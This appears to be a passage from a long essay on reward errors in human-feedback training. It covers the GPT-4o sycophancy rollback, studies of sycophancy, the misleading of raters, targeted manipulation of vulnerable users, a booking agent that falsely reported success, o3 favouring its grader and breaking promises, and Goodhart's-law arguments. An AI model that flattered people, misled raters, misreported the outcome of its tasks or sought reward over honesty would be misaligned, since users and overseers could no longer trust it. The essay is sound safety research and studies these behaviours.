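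OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In an example that Lambert reproduces, a user seemed to claim to be God, and the model answered that the user was "stepping into something very big".

Before the release, the model generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it, while some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

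By Sunday, after watching people use the model for two days, OpenAI saw that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread complaints that ChatGPT praised almost any idea and even supported delusions.

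The episode is a fair test of Christiano's claim that people would quickly notice errors in approval and that the results would be mild. People did notice within days, and the model did nothing to prevent its replacement. But the ratings from the trial did not reveal the problem, because the users who took part approved of the model. A larger trial of the same kind would probably have made the case for release look stronger. OpenAI had also been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while before April, which suggests that a sudden change gets a faster response than a steady tendency. OpenAI could undo the change for reasons unrelated to approval, since it still had the old version and controlled every copy of the new one.

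The harm from the April update was probably mild for most users. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) lists more serious harms that others have linked to sycophantic chatbots, including reinforced delusions, a teenager's suicide and a murder-suicide, and mentions the resulting lawsuits against OpenAI. These cases are not specific to that update, and a lawsuit doesn't establish what caused a death. But if the link is real, an error that is mild on average can still do irreversible harm to a few people.

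### How much of the flattery comes from approval

Before 2023, most evidence of sycophancy came from artificial tests in which users announced their views. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on more realistic tasks. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants sometimes dropped correct answers, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. The assistants also judged an argument more favourably if the user claimed to like it. When a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the error, even though they could name the right poet when asked.

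Sharma and colleagues tested whether raters encourage this by analysing 15,000 pairs of replies from human comparisons that Anthropic had collected. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, and the researchers used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature affected the rater's choice. Agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the strongest predictors, but raters also favoured truthful replies. No single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points.

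Training can turn a preference of this size into a large change in behaviour. Suppose raters pick the more agreeable of two otherwise equal replies 56% of the time. A reward model that fits their choices scores the agreeable reply ln(0.56/0.44), or about 0.24 points, higher. When training maximises reward minus the KL penalty, weighted by β, the best policy multiplies the odds of an agreeable reply by e^(0.24/β). If 10% of the reference model's replies are agreeable, the share rises to 27% with β = 0.2 and to 93% with β = 0.05. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives general conditions that connect a bias in the preference data to the reward and then to the model's behaviour.

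In practice, optimizing for approval had mixed effects on sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to tailor its feedback to users' preferences and to repeat their mistakes. But when Sharma and colleagues generated up to 32 replies per question and kept the one that the same reward model scored highest, the chosen replies repeated fewer mistakes and agreed less often with wrong suggestions. Rewards for other qualities, such as truthfulness, can outweigh the reward for agreement. Claude 2 was also somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began.

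Yang and colleagues looked for its origin in three small open models whose developers had released a version from each stage of training: pretraining on a large body of text, fine-tuning on example conversations, and preference training on comparisons between replies. Each cell in the table gives the score after fine-tuning, then the score of the finished model.

| Measure of sycophancy, in % | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
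|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer when the user argues against it | 53.4 → 42.6 | 60.5 → 67.9 | 50.9 → 45.7 |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 91.8 → 91.7 | 79.6 → 93.5 | 84.8 → 93.5 |
| Validates the user, avoids direct advice or accepts a doubtful premise | 76.6 → 74.5 | 83.9 → 86.8 | 74.5 → 74.0 |

The finished models agreed with users' opinions more than nine times in ten, but most of the sycophancy was present before preference training. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of the nine comparisons, and the average increase in those four was 4.2 points. The largest late increase was in how often OLMo 3 agreed with users' opinions, and it came mostly from a further training stage that rewarded verifiable answers. These models have only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and their scores may not apply to the leading commercial models of 2026. Only the developers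 of those commercial models could trace sycophancy through training in the same way, because the intermediate versions are not public.

Earlier studies disagree about whether pretrained models are sycophantic. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) explain part of the disagreement by separating two behaviours. They tested 13 versions of models from five families. The first behaviour, deferring to claims in the question, already appeared in every pretrained model, and these models gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable source. The second, dropping an answer because the user objects, was largely absent from pretrained models but appeared in every later version.

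They also measured how firmly a model held its answer. A model changes its answer only if the user's claim outweighs the lead that answer had over the alternative. If the lead is 3 units of log-odds and the claim removes 2, the answer stays the same even though the claim had an effect. A study that counts only changed answers can therefore mistake confidence for resistance to influence. When the user's objection named another answer, most of the later versions gave up firmly held answers about as often as shaky ones, which looks more like compliance than reconsideration. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that this matters for oversight, because a model that treats every challenge as a sign of error may give in to a human who is wrong.

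These findings don't rule out human approval as a cause of flattery. Developers can train models on example conversations from existing models, as OpenAI says it does, and if those existing models learned to flatter from ratings, the new ones will learn it from their examples. GPT-4o's training also included a reward based on its own users' clicks, which differs from the preference training used in the open models. Most likely, models start with a tendency to agree, which a reward for approval may strengthen and often fails to remove.

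### Persuading raters that wrong answers are right

Persuasion is worse for oversight than flattery, because a persuaded rater can no longer tell which answers are wrong. A flattered user may enjoy the agreement and still know the facts.

The best-known experiment is by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Then 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. The evaluators saw outputs from before and after the reinforcement learning without knowing which was which.

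| Task and source of the training reward | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, the two simplest tests for each problem | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely improved correctness. Evaluators found the trained model's invented evidence more convincing, and its arguments for wrong answers had fewer contradictions. Its incorrect programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the students wrote.

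These figures are poor evidence of what ordinary RLHF does. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and argue that major bugs may explain much of the result, because they made the training unrealistic and very prone to reward hacking. After fixing the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claim. Wen defends the setup as realistic, according to a commenter on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* who was not persuaded. The programming reward also came from running tests, so we can learn little about approval from that part of the study in any case. But Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and they say this has happened in production systems.

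*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides separate evidence by comparing a model before and after RLHF. After RLHF, more than 80% of the model's replies got a perfect rating, a much higher share than before. On one of the benchmarks, it also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements). Evaluators' satisfaction rose while the model became more misleading, though this doesn't show that they came to believe falsehoods.

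### Different behaviour for different users

A model trained on paid raters' feedback usually has no information about the person who will judge a reply, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. Training on feedback from its users can also teach it what works on a particular user.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. In one setting, users talked to a therapy chatbot about urges such as wanting to take drugs. When every user rewarded encouragement, the model learned to give it within a few rounds of training. When only 2% of users did, the model learned to recognise them from their background information. It encouraged their harmful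 behaviour and gave appropriate advice to nearly everyone else.

Suppose good advice earns 1 point from ordinary users and 0 from the vulnerable 2%, and encouragement earns the reverse. Giving everyone good advice averages 0.98 points, and encouraging everyone averages 0.02. A model that tells the two groups apart and gives each the response it rewards averages 1 point. That 0.02-point gain over good advice for everyone was enough for training to produce this behavior. The behavior is also hard to spot, because someone who reads 30 random conversations has a 55% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored no worse than the original.

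In another setting, the model tried to book tickets with a tool that returned an error the user couldn't see. Admitting the error tended to earn a thumbs-down, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to question whether the trip was a good idea. When the researchers gave a model from the therapy setting a private space to reason in, it almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being.

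Larger models, up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful under the same training. All the experiments used simulated users, however, and Williams and colleagues accept that some of the feedback was unrealistic. The experiments show that training can produce targeted manipulation when the feedback rewards it, but not how often commercial models behave this way.

Under Christiano's proposal, users would think for hours before giving a rating, so even a vulnerable user might reject encouragement to take drugs. In the experiment, the same user rates the response immediately and bears the harm. In a trial like OpenAI's, which compares average ratings, the targeted model would appear to be a slight improvement.

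### Whether o3 learned to side with its grader

A model that behaves well in training may have learned either the behaviour itself or how to work out what earns reward. The difference matters when the reward changes or is absent. In one test, the text given to a version of OpenAI's o3 included a stray mention of a grader (the process that scores a model's outputs) that rewarded even numbers. When the user asked for a random odd number, the model answered 4.

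One such case shows little about how general the tendency is. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured it by changing what a model believes about its grader. They describe the method in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* and in a longer paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, and trained two copies of the model on them. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards a certain coding style and users who prefer the opposite, while the other copy's documents described the reverse. The researchers avoided stating the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might recognise that as a test.

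The *grader gap* is how often the first copy uses the style minus how often the second copy does. If the first copy uses it in 70% of programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour. A model whose style doesn't depend on either party's preference has a gap of zero, and a model that follows the users has a negative gap. The two parties must have opposite preferences, because a model that learned only that its grader liked a style might adopt it on the assumption that users liked it too.

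The researchers applied this to four versions of o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which aimed to improve capability and included no safety training. They set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. On average across 14 kinds of coding task, later versions sided more with the grader against each of these three. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two of the three against each other.

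A later experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it needed that tool to complete its task. In the documents, OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite of what the grader preferred.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
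| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke promises about as often before it learned from the documents, so they weren't the cause. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty was enough to stop most of the promise-breaking. The pattern was the same in a second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports.

The method also usually identified the right motive when the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please leadership. The exception was the model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had separately trained a model to hack its rewards. That model's average grader gap on one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 in the original model.

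These results fit Byrnes's expectation that reinforcement learning will wear away the good behaviour that models get from human text. They are weaker evidence that o3 wanted approval, because the grader in the documents was an automated process that scored code. The late version sided against the leadership, which was closer to an overseer whose good opinion might matter. The test doesn't distinguish a model that values a high score for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other goal, and nothing in the test resembles pride in honesty when nobody is watching. The evidence also comes from a single training run and mostly short coding tasks, and safety training might have changed the result.

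A reward-seeking model may do well on safety tests simply because it treats each test as another grader. The method in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* could also be used to check whether a model flatters people because it believes flattery earns reward. In the comments on the paper, one of the researchers welcomed this use but said they had not explored such uses much.

### Better raters, later feedback and written principles

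Better raters catch more errors, but they still struggle with hard questions. Sharma and colleagues showed crowd-workers a truthful correction of a common misconception and a persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception. The workers usually chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. Experts may do better, as some of OpenAI's testers did with GPT-4o, but their doubts help only if developers act on them. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over such concerns even when user trials look good.

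AI can help with the judging. Sharma and colleagues made a reward model less sycophantic just by adding a request for truthful answers to the start of the conversation it scored. They also had a model instructed to be sycophantic generate 4,096 replies to each of the hardest misconceptions, and kept the highest-scoring one. With the ordinary reward model, that reply was sycophantic about 75% of the time. Even a perfect judge would have had to choose a sycophantic reply about 25% of the time.

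Using an AI judge to filter training data can also lead a model to a different harmful behavior. Williams and colleagues used a judge to remove harmful conversations, which often reduced the harm. But in the booking setting, the model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and learned to talk users out of booking, which the judge was worse at catching. Adding ordinary safety examples was even less effective. The therapy chatbot remained harmful even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the training data, though its scores on standard safety tests improved.

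Feedback given in hindsight would deal with some of these cases. A user who rates a booking at the airport, for example, will notice that there is no ticket. But later feedback helps only if the harm has appeared by then and the user connects it with the advice. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the rollback, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. It says OpenAI will give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, but reports no results from this change.

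Feedback given after a decision can still come too early to reflect the harm. In an experiment by Williams and colleagues, users asked a chatbot whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and gave feedback again after deciding. Those who tried it had a good experience at first and rated the chatbot higher, so it learned to leave out the drawbacks. Waiting longer would reveal more of the damage, but it would also reward the model for influencing the user in the meantime. MONA removes that incentive, but not the reward for flattery within a single step.

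Written principles give developers a standard that doesn't depend on what users enjoy. In April 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy. The rule didn't prevent the update because no release test measured sycophancy and the new reward favoured it. Williams and colleagues also gave their AI judge a list of principles, but this version was not clearly better than the others. A person or model still has to judge whether a reply meets the principles, and can make the same mistakes as a rater.

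These remedies don't address the flattery that models learn before anyone rates their replies. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend choosing and editing the data at every stage of training. They looked in each finished model for the internal pattern associated with sycophancy, and the four datasets that activated it most were all collections of example conversations. Developers choose those examples, so they could remove some of the flattery without waiting for better raters.

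## What counts as a small error in a reward

Better raters and written principles can make approval more accurate, but they won't make it perfect. How much the remaining error matters depends on where it falls as well as its size. An overseer could fairly say her errors are small if she misjudges every plan slightly, or if she misjudges only one plan in a million. Relying on her is safe in the first case but may not be in the second.

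### Error that is small everywhere

Suppose the overseer's rating of every available plan is within ε of the plan's true value. Call the truly best plan b and the top-rated plan c. Since c has at least as high a rating as b,

true value of c ≥ rating of c − ε ≥ rating of b − ε ≥ true value of b − 2ε.

An agent that takes the top-rated plan therefore loses at most 2ε, however many plans it searches. If ratings on a scale from 0 to 10 are never off by more than half a point, the agent never loses more than 1 point. The false report on the payment module had an error of 7 points, so the bound there was 14 points and guaranteed nothing.

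The argument extends to rewards over time. If every step's proxy reward is within ε of its true reward, a policy's proxy and true returns differ by at most ε + γε + γ²ε + …, which is ε/(1 − γ). A policy that maximises the proxy return therefore falls short of the best true return by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, that is 2 points. A longer horizon raises both the possible loss and the possible return. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible return is 1/(1 − γ), or 100 points here, so the loss is at most a fraction 2ε of that return, or 2%.

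In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a dialogue with Eli Tyre, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that Goodhart's law is about generalisation, not approximation. He says that a reward does no great harm if it is approximately right everywhere, and that the trouble comes from rewards that are accurate in some situations and far off in others. He allows some exceptions, such as larger errors about outcomes that rank near the bottom under both the reward and the person's real values, because an agent is unlikely to choose those anyway.

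Tyre had doubts. At 20 he tried to maximise the number of pages he read each day, and he drifted towards light, quick books. He thought the problem was a poor approximation, not an unfamiliar situation. It could be both, because page counts were probably a fair measure for the books he would have read anyway, until he began choosing books for their page counts. But his example shows that a measure can fail in ordinary situations.

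Few realistic proxies are accurate everywhere. *Correlated Proxies* examines traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and RLHF, and concludes that in many cases of reward hacking the proxy and the true reward differ by arbitrarily large amounts in some states. In the traffic simulator, higher average speed correlates with shorter commutes as long as the cars drive much as people do. Training a policy to maximise average speed breaks that correlation, and commutes become longer than under the original policy.

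### Error that is small on average

Developers can easily measure a reward model's average error on typical replies. Suppose an overseer rates actions from 0 to 1 and is exactly right, except that one action in a million is worthless and gets the top rating. Her average error is one millionth, and a check of 10,000 random ratings would miss the problem 99% of the time. An agent that takes the top-rated action will choose a worthless action whenever its search includes one. If it searches N random actions, the chance that at least one is worthless is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^N.

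| Candidates searched | Chance of meeting a badly overrated action |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 10 million | Over 99.99% |

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyses this problem for language models. In *best-of-N* sampling, a base model writes N replies and returns the one the reward model scores highest. If the reward model's mean squared error on the base model's replies is ε², the loss from its errors can grow in proportion to √(N · ε²), ignoring logarithmic factors.

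The square root comes from concentrating the error where it does the most harm. If only one reply in N has an error, that error can be as large as ε√N without changing the mean squared error. A sample of N replies will include such a reply 63% of the time. With ε = 0.001, the error can be about 0.03 in a search over a thousand replies and 1, the whole scale, in a search over a million.

A larger N also makes the sample more likely to contain an excellent reply, so increasing N usually helps at first. Huang and colleagues note that developers may be unable to tell at what N it starts to do harm, especially for individual prompts.

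It helps to limit how much the system favours replies that the reference model rarely gives. For any policy π,

average error under π ≤ √(C · ε²),

where C is the average of π(y)/π_ref(y) over the replies y that π gives. If π at most doubles the probability of any reply, C is at most 2, and an ε of 0.001 becomes an average error of at most 0.0014. If π always gives a reply that the reference model gives once in a million times, C is a million and the bound is 1. Huang and colleagues use this in an algorithm that penalises the *chi-squared divergence*, which is C − 1 up to a constant factor. They prove that with a fixed penalty, the algorithm's guaranteed performance doesn't fall as N grows.

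*Correlated Proxies* similarly proves that, in reinforcement learning, a chi-squared penalty guarantees a minimum improvement in true reward. The penalty has to be stronger when the correlation r between proxy and true reward under the base policy is weaker. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives the required strength as √(1 − r²) times the standard deviation of the proxy. That factor is 0.44 for a correlation of 0.9 and 0.14 for a correlation of 0.99, so even a highly correlated proxy needs a substantial penalty.

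### Light and heavy tails

The KL penalty in RLHF uses the logarithm of the probability ratio, so it penalizes large changes in the probability of rare replies much less than a chi-squared penalty does. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that whether the KL penalty is enough can depend on the *tail* of the error, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. The probability of an extreme value falls at least exponentially in a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal distribution, and more slowly than any exponential in a heavy-tailed one, such as that of financial returns.

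A model can add about one point to its average score by giving a reply that scores t once in every t replies. Its KL divergence from the reference model then depends on the probability that a reply from the reference model scores that high. The table compares a light tail, where that probability is e^−t, with a heavy tail, where it is 1/t².

| Score of the rare reply | How often the model gives it | KL cost with a light tail | KL cost with a heavy tail |
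|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 0.94 | 0.036 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.006 |

With the light tail, gaining the point requires about the same divergence from the reference model however extreme the reply is. With the heavy tail, the required divergence shrinks towards zero as the reply gets more extreme. The model can therefore gain any number of points with almost no divergence by giving wildly overrated replies very rarely and otherwise behaving like the reference model. If the error has a heavy tail and true utility has a light one, the proxy reward can grow without limit while true utility ends up no higher than before training. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart". "Catastrophic" here means that optimisation achieved nothing, which is far milder than an irreversible loss of human control.

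They also prove that if true utility has no upper limit, and utility and error are independent and both light-tailed, then true utility under the best policy grows without limit as developers weaken the KL penalty. The error has no upper limit in this case either, so a reward that is accurate everywhere is sufficient for a good result but not necessary.

The bad policies exist under heavy-tailed error, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think the KL divergence would more likely grow along with the reward, which might let true utility grow too. The problem is not specific to KL, since they get a similar result for an agent that picks at random among outputs scoring above a threshold, as the threshold rises.

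Kwa and colleagues tested which kind of tail real reward models have, using two open ones with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, as did the smaller model's scores for random strings of tokens. The larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous. They then used an optimisation method to search for strings that the larger model would overrate. A chat model that gave the best of these strings 1% of the time would raise its average score by only about 0.02 points, at a KL divergence of about 13. This suggests light-tailed error, though they measured the scores rather than the error and could search only a tiny fraction of the possible strings.

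Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, agree that common open reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. But they describe a stronger search, an attack called TOMPA, that works directly on tokens and has found worse cases, in which nonsense gets abnormally high scores. So a reward model can look well behaved on everything its developers sample and still have extreme errors that an optimiser can reach.

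Zhang and colleagues also made a reward heavy-tailed by raising its scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping their signs. This leaves the ranking of replies unchanged, but under a KL penalty, true quality (as estimated by a stronger reward model) rose and then collapsed. True quality stayed much higher with a *Rényi divergence*, which raises the probability ratio to a power before averaging. For the heavy tail in the table, a Rényi divergence of order 2 stays near 0.7 instead of vanishing. They prove that, for tails somewhat lighter than that one, such a penalty limits how far the proxy reward can rise, but this doesn't guarantee that true reward improves.

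The tail can also differ from one prompt to the next. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimated it for 500 prompts, using 1,024 replies to each, and found that it varied widely. The paper uses bounded rewards and calls a tail heavy when many replies score close to the maximum, so its results don't bear directly on Kwa and colleagues' theorems. But the results suggest that one fixed penalty will be too strong for some prompts and too weak for others.

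According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimising a proxy usually remains useful if the true goal has a heavier tail than the error, and becomes useless and then harmful as the error's tail gets relatively heavier. This pattern can fail when the goal and error depend on each other, as Kwa and colleagues expect they do in practice. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) constructs a case in which the error is heavy-tailed and the goal falls *faster* if the error's tail is lighter. Developers would therefore need to know how the errors relate to the goal, as well as how large the errors can get.

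### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

A reward can also be wrong because it gives credit for a step towards the goal as if the step were valuable in itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how much damage this can do in an environment with only three states.

The agent spends most of its time in a common state that earns nothing. When it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability p and reaches an instrumental goal, where it loses 1 point per step. From there it can move to the terminal goal, which earns M points, and then it returns to the common state. It can also stay at the instrumental goal indefinitely.

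When M = 100 and p = 0.01, the best policy always moves on and earns p(M − 1)/(1 + 2p), or 0.97 points per step on average. Suppose the proxy is correct except that it awards M/20, or 5 points, at the instrumental goal. Staying there earns 5 proxy points per step, while moving on earns an average of about 1. The agent therefore stays, and its true average is −1 point per step, the worst possible. With this proxy, the agent stays whenever p is below 1/19.

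This result is consistent with the 2ε bound. The proxy is wrong by 6 points in one state, so the bound allows a loss of 12, and the actual loss is 1.97. But the bound is no help here, because the agent's true average can only range from −1 to 0.97, so no policy could lose more than 1.97. An error of 6 points is about 6% of the range of rewards but three times the range of averages the agent can achieve. The earlier guarantee, a loss of at most a 2ε share of the largest possible return, is similarly weak wherever the best policy can earn only a small part of that return. In this environment, the error would have to be below about 2 points for the best policy to still score highest under the proxy.

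Marklund and colleagues prove a more general version for proxies that mix the true reward with a state's *value*, which measures how good the future looks from there. However small the share of value in the mix, the agent gets stuck at the instrumental goal if M is large enough and p small enough. This happens because the environment prevents the agent from returning often to the high-reward state but lets it linger in a state that is promising but unrewarding.

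Human choices easily produce such a mixture. In the paper's example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, and her assistant can't tell whether she likes vegetables or wants to be healthy. When people compare two short clips of behaviour, they tend to prefer the one that ends in a more promising position. A standard method of reward learning assumes they count only the rewards within the clip. Marklund and colleagues prove that if the clips are single steps and people also count the value of the final position, then with unlimited comparisons the method learns the value function instead of the reward. More data doesn't help, because the method misinterprets the choices.

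In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to get past a ladder to reach a key. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent to play the game using a learned reward. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there, apparently because the reward model scored that position highly.

The mistake does less damage if the agent can't collect the same credit repeatedly. MONA's approval is meant to forecast value, but training uses it only to compare actions at the current step and never adds it up across steps. In the three-state example, an accurate forecast is higher for moving on than for staying, so a MONA agent moves on. An agent trained on the sum of these forecasts could earn more by staying put. Another option is to reward an action's *advantage*, which is its value minus that of the best available action. This is zero for the best action and negative for the others, so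 lingering earns nothing extra. According to Marklund and colleagues, Knox and colleagues (2024) found that an exact advantage preserves the best policies, but that agents maximising a learned approximation did poorly in several environments.

### Which errors human ratings have

Human ratings combine several of these errors. Raters slightly prefer agreeable replies, which is a small error spread over many ratings. The 2% of simulated users who rewarded encouragement to take drugs made large errors, but these hardly affected the average. Any overseer who rates a step by how promising it looks is also rating a means to the goal rather than the goal itself.

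Wentworth avoids the word "bias" for such errors because it suggests ratings that are only slightly off, whereas he thinks they are "predictably spectacularly far off from what humans actually want in many regimes". His everyday examples are milder. A visitor to a theme park may spend 95% of the day in queues but remember mostly the rides, and people misjudge how much a long commute will affect their happiness. He expects mild optimisation of such ratings to produce something like the modern economy, not extinction. The experiments with language models are better evidence for his view, since they include ratings that reward the opposite of what a user needs.

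Tyre suggested that a trillion varied examples might specify a concept like happiness well enough, even if nobody can define it. Wentworth agreed that an AI that pursued that concept might turn out all right. But he expects training to produce an AI that pursues high ratings, because that earns more reward wherever the ratings and the concept differ. More examples would reduce random mistakes, but not mistakes that raters make consistently.

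Ratings have the advantage that they usually have a maximum. An overseer who rates from 0 to 10 can't overrate an action by more than 10 points, so heavy-tailed scores are more likely to come from a reward model that extrapolates beyond its data. But a bounded scale hides how bad a disaster is. Kwa and colleagues point out that a stock-trading agent with bounded rewards has no incentive to take huge losses into account. Similarly, if the overseer gives 0 both to a missed deadline and to the loss of the company, the agent has no reason to prefer the missed deadline.

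The approval-based designs try to avoid large errors by limiting the agent to actions that the overseer understands. If her ratings of those actions are all within ε, the 2ε bound applies to them:

loss ≤ (value of the best action − value of the best action she understands) + 2ε.

The term in brackets is the value lost by missing moves like AlphaGo's move 37. This loss can be large, but it is a missed opportunity, and it becomes dangerous only when every action the overseer understands is bad.

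Small errors can still add up over a long task. Suppose the overseer forecasts how each weekly step will affect a ten-week project worth up to 100 points, and every forecast is within 1 point. Each week the assistant may choose a step that is 2 points worse than the best one, which could lose 20 points by the end. The project would be mediocre but not ruined, which is roughly what Christiano meant by failing gracefully. A task with a thousand steps would have no useful guarantee unless the forecasts were much more accurate or the overseer could correct mistakes along the way.

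The main weakness is that the overseer judges which actions she understands, and she can be wrong about that too. She thought she understood the report on the payment module, for example. Suppose she rejects 99% of the badly overrated actions because she recognises that she doesn't understand them. If one action in a million was badly overrated before, about one in 100 million still gets through. A search over a million actions then has about a 1% chance of finding one, down from 63%, but a search over 100 million has a 63% chance again.

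Penalties such as KL and chi-squared keep the agent close to familiar behaviour, so they don't depend on whether the overseer thinks she understands a plan. Developers can check ratings of familiar actions against what happened when people took them. They have no such record for an unfamiliar plan that merely seems clear, and a more capable agent will find more such plans.

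## The argument that a small error leads to catastrophe

An agent that finds more misleading plans will do more damage, but damage is not yet catastrophe. The argument that connects them has four premises:

1. Any reward that people write, or goal that an AI learns, will be wrong somewhere.
2. A strong optimiser seeks out the places where the error raises its score.
3. Human values are fragile, so a future that lacks just one of them can be worth almost nothing.
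4. People cannot correct a sufficiently powerful system's mistakes afterwards.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* is a recent defence of the first premise, which it links to an irreversible loss of control. The second and third premises come mainly from Yudkowsky, the second from *Goodhart's Curse* on Arbital and the third from *Value is Fragile* (2009). The fourth appears in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) set out a similar argument step by step but take no position on whether it is right.

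Suppose a city surveys its residents every week on how satisfied they are, and tells an AI to maximize the average score. A weak AI can only adjust the bus timetable. A stronger one runs the city's services, writes to residents and chooses whom to survey. The strongest can do anything that physics allows. The error can also vary in size, depending on whether the survey covers nearly everything residents care about or only their comfort.

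### Every goal is wrong somewhere

Kovarik and colleagues trace the first premise to the difficulty of defining what people care about. Concepts such as "happiness" and "being alive" depend on abstractions that nobody knows how to express in terms of fundamental physics. The city asks people instead of defining these concepts, so it depends on their answers.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* adds that even if reported satisfaction were exactly what the city wanted, any one of three limits on training would make the finished system fall short of that objective. A finite model cannot represent the best policy perfectly. The model learns from a limited sample of past surveys, which differ from future ones. And training stops before it finds the model's best settings.

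The premise is hard to deny, but it doesn't establish much, because the outcome depends on whether developers can get an AI's values close enough to human values. Grace (2022) points out in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that people would probably disagree about values even after long reflection, and that one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. Human values therefore cover a range, and an AI whose values fell within it might produce a future no worse than one shaped by some other human.

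*Take Goodhart Seriously* replies that nobody can know in advance how close the reward must be to the true goal, because measuring the distance would require writing that goal down. It therefore calls for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI. Not knowing where the breaking point lies is a reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that the breaking point is near.

### Goodhart's Curse

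Yudkowsky's *Goodhart's Curse* combines Goodhart's law with the optimiser's curse. The optimiser's curse is that the option with the highest estimated value has probably been overestimated, even if the estimates are right on average.

Arbital illustrates this with numbers that also fit the city. Suppose the AI compares ten policies. Five are familiar, and each is worth $10 to a resident. The AI's estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $2. The other five are untested schemes that would each do $20 of harm, and the AI's estimates for these have a standard deviation of $100. The AI will choose one of the harmful schemes about 90% of the time, and will typically expect a benefit of about $100 from it. The AI underestimates the schemes as often as it overestimates them, but it never chooses one with a low estimate.

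Better data would shrink these errors but would not correct a mistake in the definition of the goal, which is the kind of mistake Goodhart's law applies to. Yudkowsky argues that it would not be enough to tell the AI that the survey is only evidence of what residents want, because someone would still have to specify how the AI should work out what they want, and optimisation would magnify any error in that instruction too.

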